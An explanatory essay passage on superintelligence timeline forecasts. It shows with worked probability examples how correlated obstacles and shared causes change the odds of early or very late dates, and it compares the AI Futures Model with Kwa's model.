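An obstacle can delay superintelligence by decades, but overcoming it quickly can save only a few years, because the date can't be earlier than today. Forecasts therefore extend much further towards late dates than early ones. In December 2025 Lifland gave a median of mid-2032, with a 10% chance of a date before mid-2027 and a 10% chance of one after 2085. In August the three forecasters' medians for an automated coder were about two years apart, but the dates by which they were 90% confident of having one were 2030, 2050 and 2070. They agreed fairly well on what would happen if nothing went wrong, but not on how likely a serious obstacle was.

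Multiplying the probabilities of overcoming several obstacles can give a misleading forecast. Suppose each of six obstacles (data, checking, long tasks, errors, learning on the job and the limits of automated research) has a 70% chance of being overcome by 2032. Multiplying gives 0.7^6, or 12%. This calculation assumes that overcoming one obstacle doesn't change the chance of overcoming the others, that AI must overcome all six, and that they are six different problems. If agents fail at long tasks mainly because they can't judge their own work, the calculation counts one weakness twice.

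The obstacles also share causes. Suppose there is an even chance that automated research works well. If it does, each obstacle has a 95% chance of being overcome by 2032, and if it doesn't, each has a 45% chance. Each obstacle's overall chance is still 70%, but the chance of overcoming all six is now 37%, about three times the first answer.

Treating obstacles as independent can also make very long delays look less likely than they are. For example, three obstacles might each have a 20% chance of delaying superintelligence by ten years. If they are independent and researchers must deal with them one after another, there is a 51% chance of no delay and less than a 1% chance of a thirty-year delay. If all three depend on the same missing discovery, there is an 80% chance of no delay and a 20% chance of a thirty-year delay. The average delay is six years in both cases. If researchers can work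 on all three obstacles at once, the delays overlap and add at most ten years.

The AI Futures Model allows for some of these connections by linking how fast AI improves at coding to how fast its research taste improves. In the December version, research sped up at least as sharply as in *AI 2027* in 17% of all simulations, and in 35% of those that automated coding by 2027. Kwa's model instead samples its main assumptions independently, and it gives dates after 2036 only when automation is slow and software improvements also become much harder to find. If each of these conditions had a 20% chance, both would occur 4% of the time if independent, but up to 20% of the time with a common cause. His model may therefore understate the chance of a late date.

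Shared causes also explain why a single piece of news can move a forecast by years. In the example with six obstacles, learning that one has been overcome makes it more likely that automated research works well, which raises the chance that the other five will also be overcome by 2032 from 40% to 53%. If the obstacles were independent, that chance would be 17% both before and after the news.
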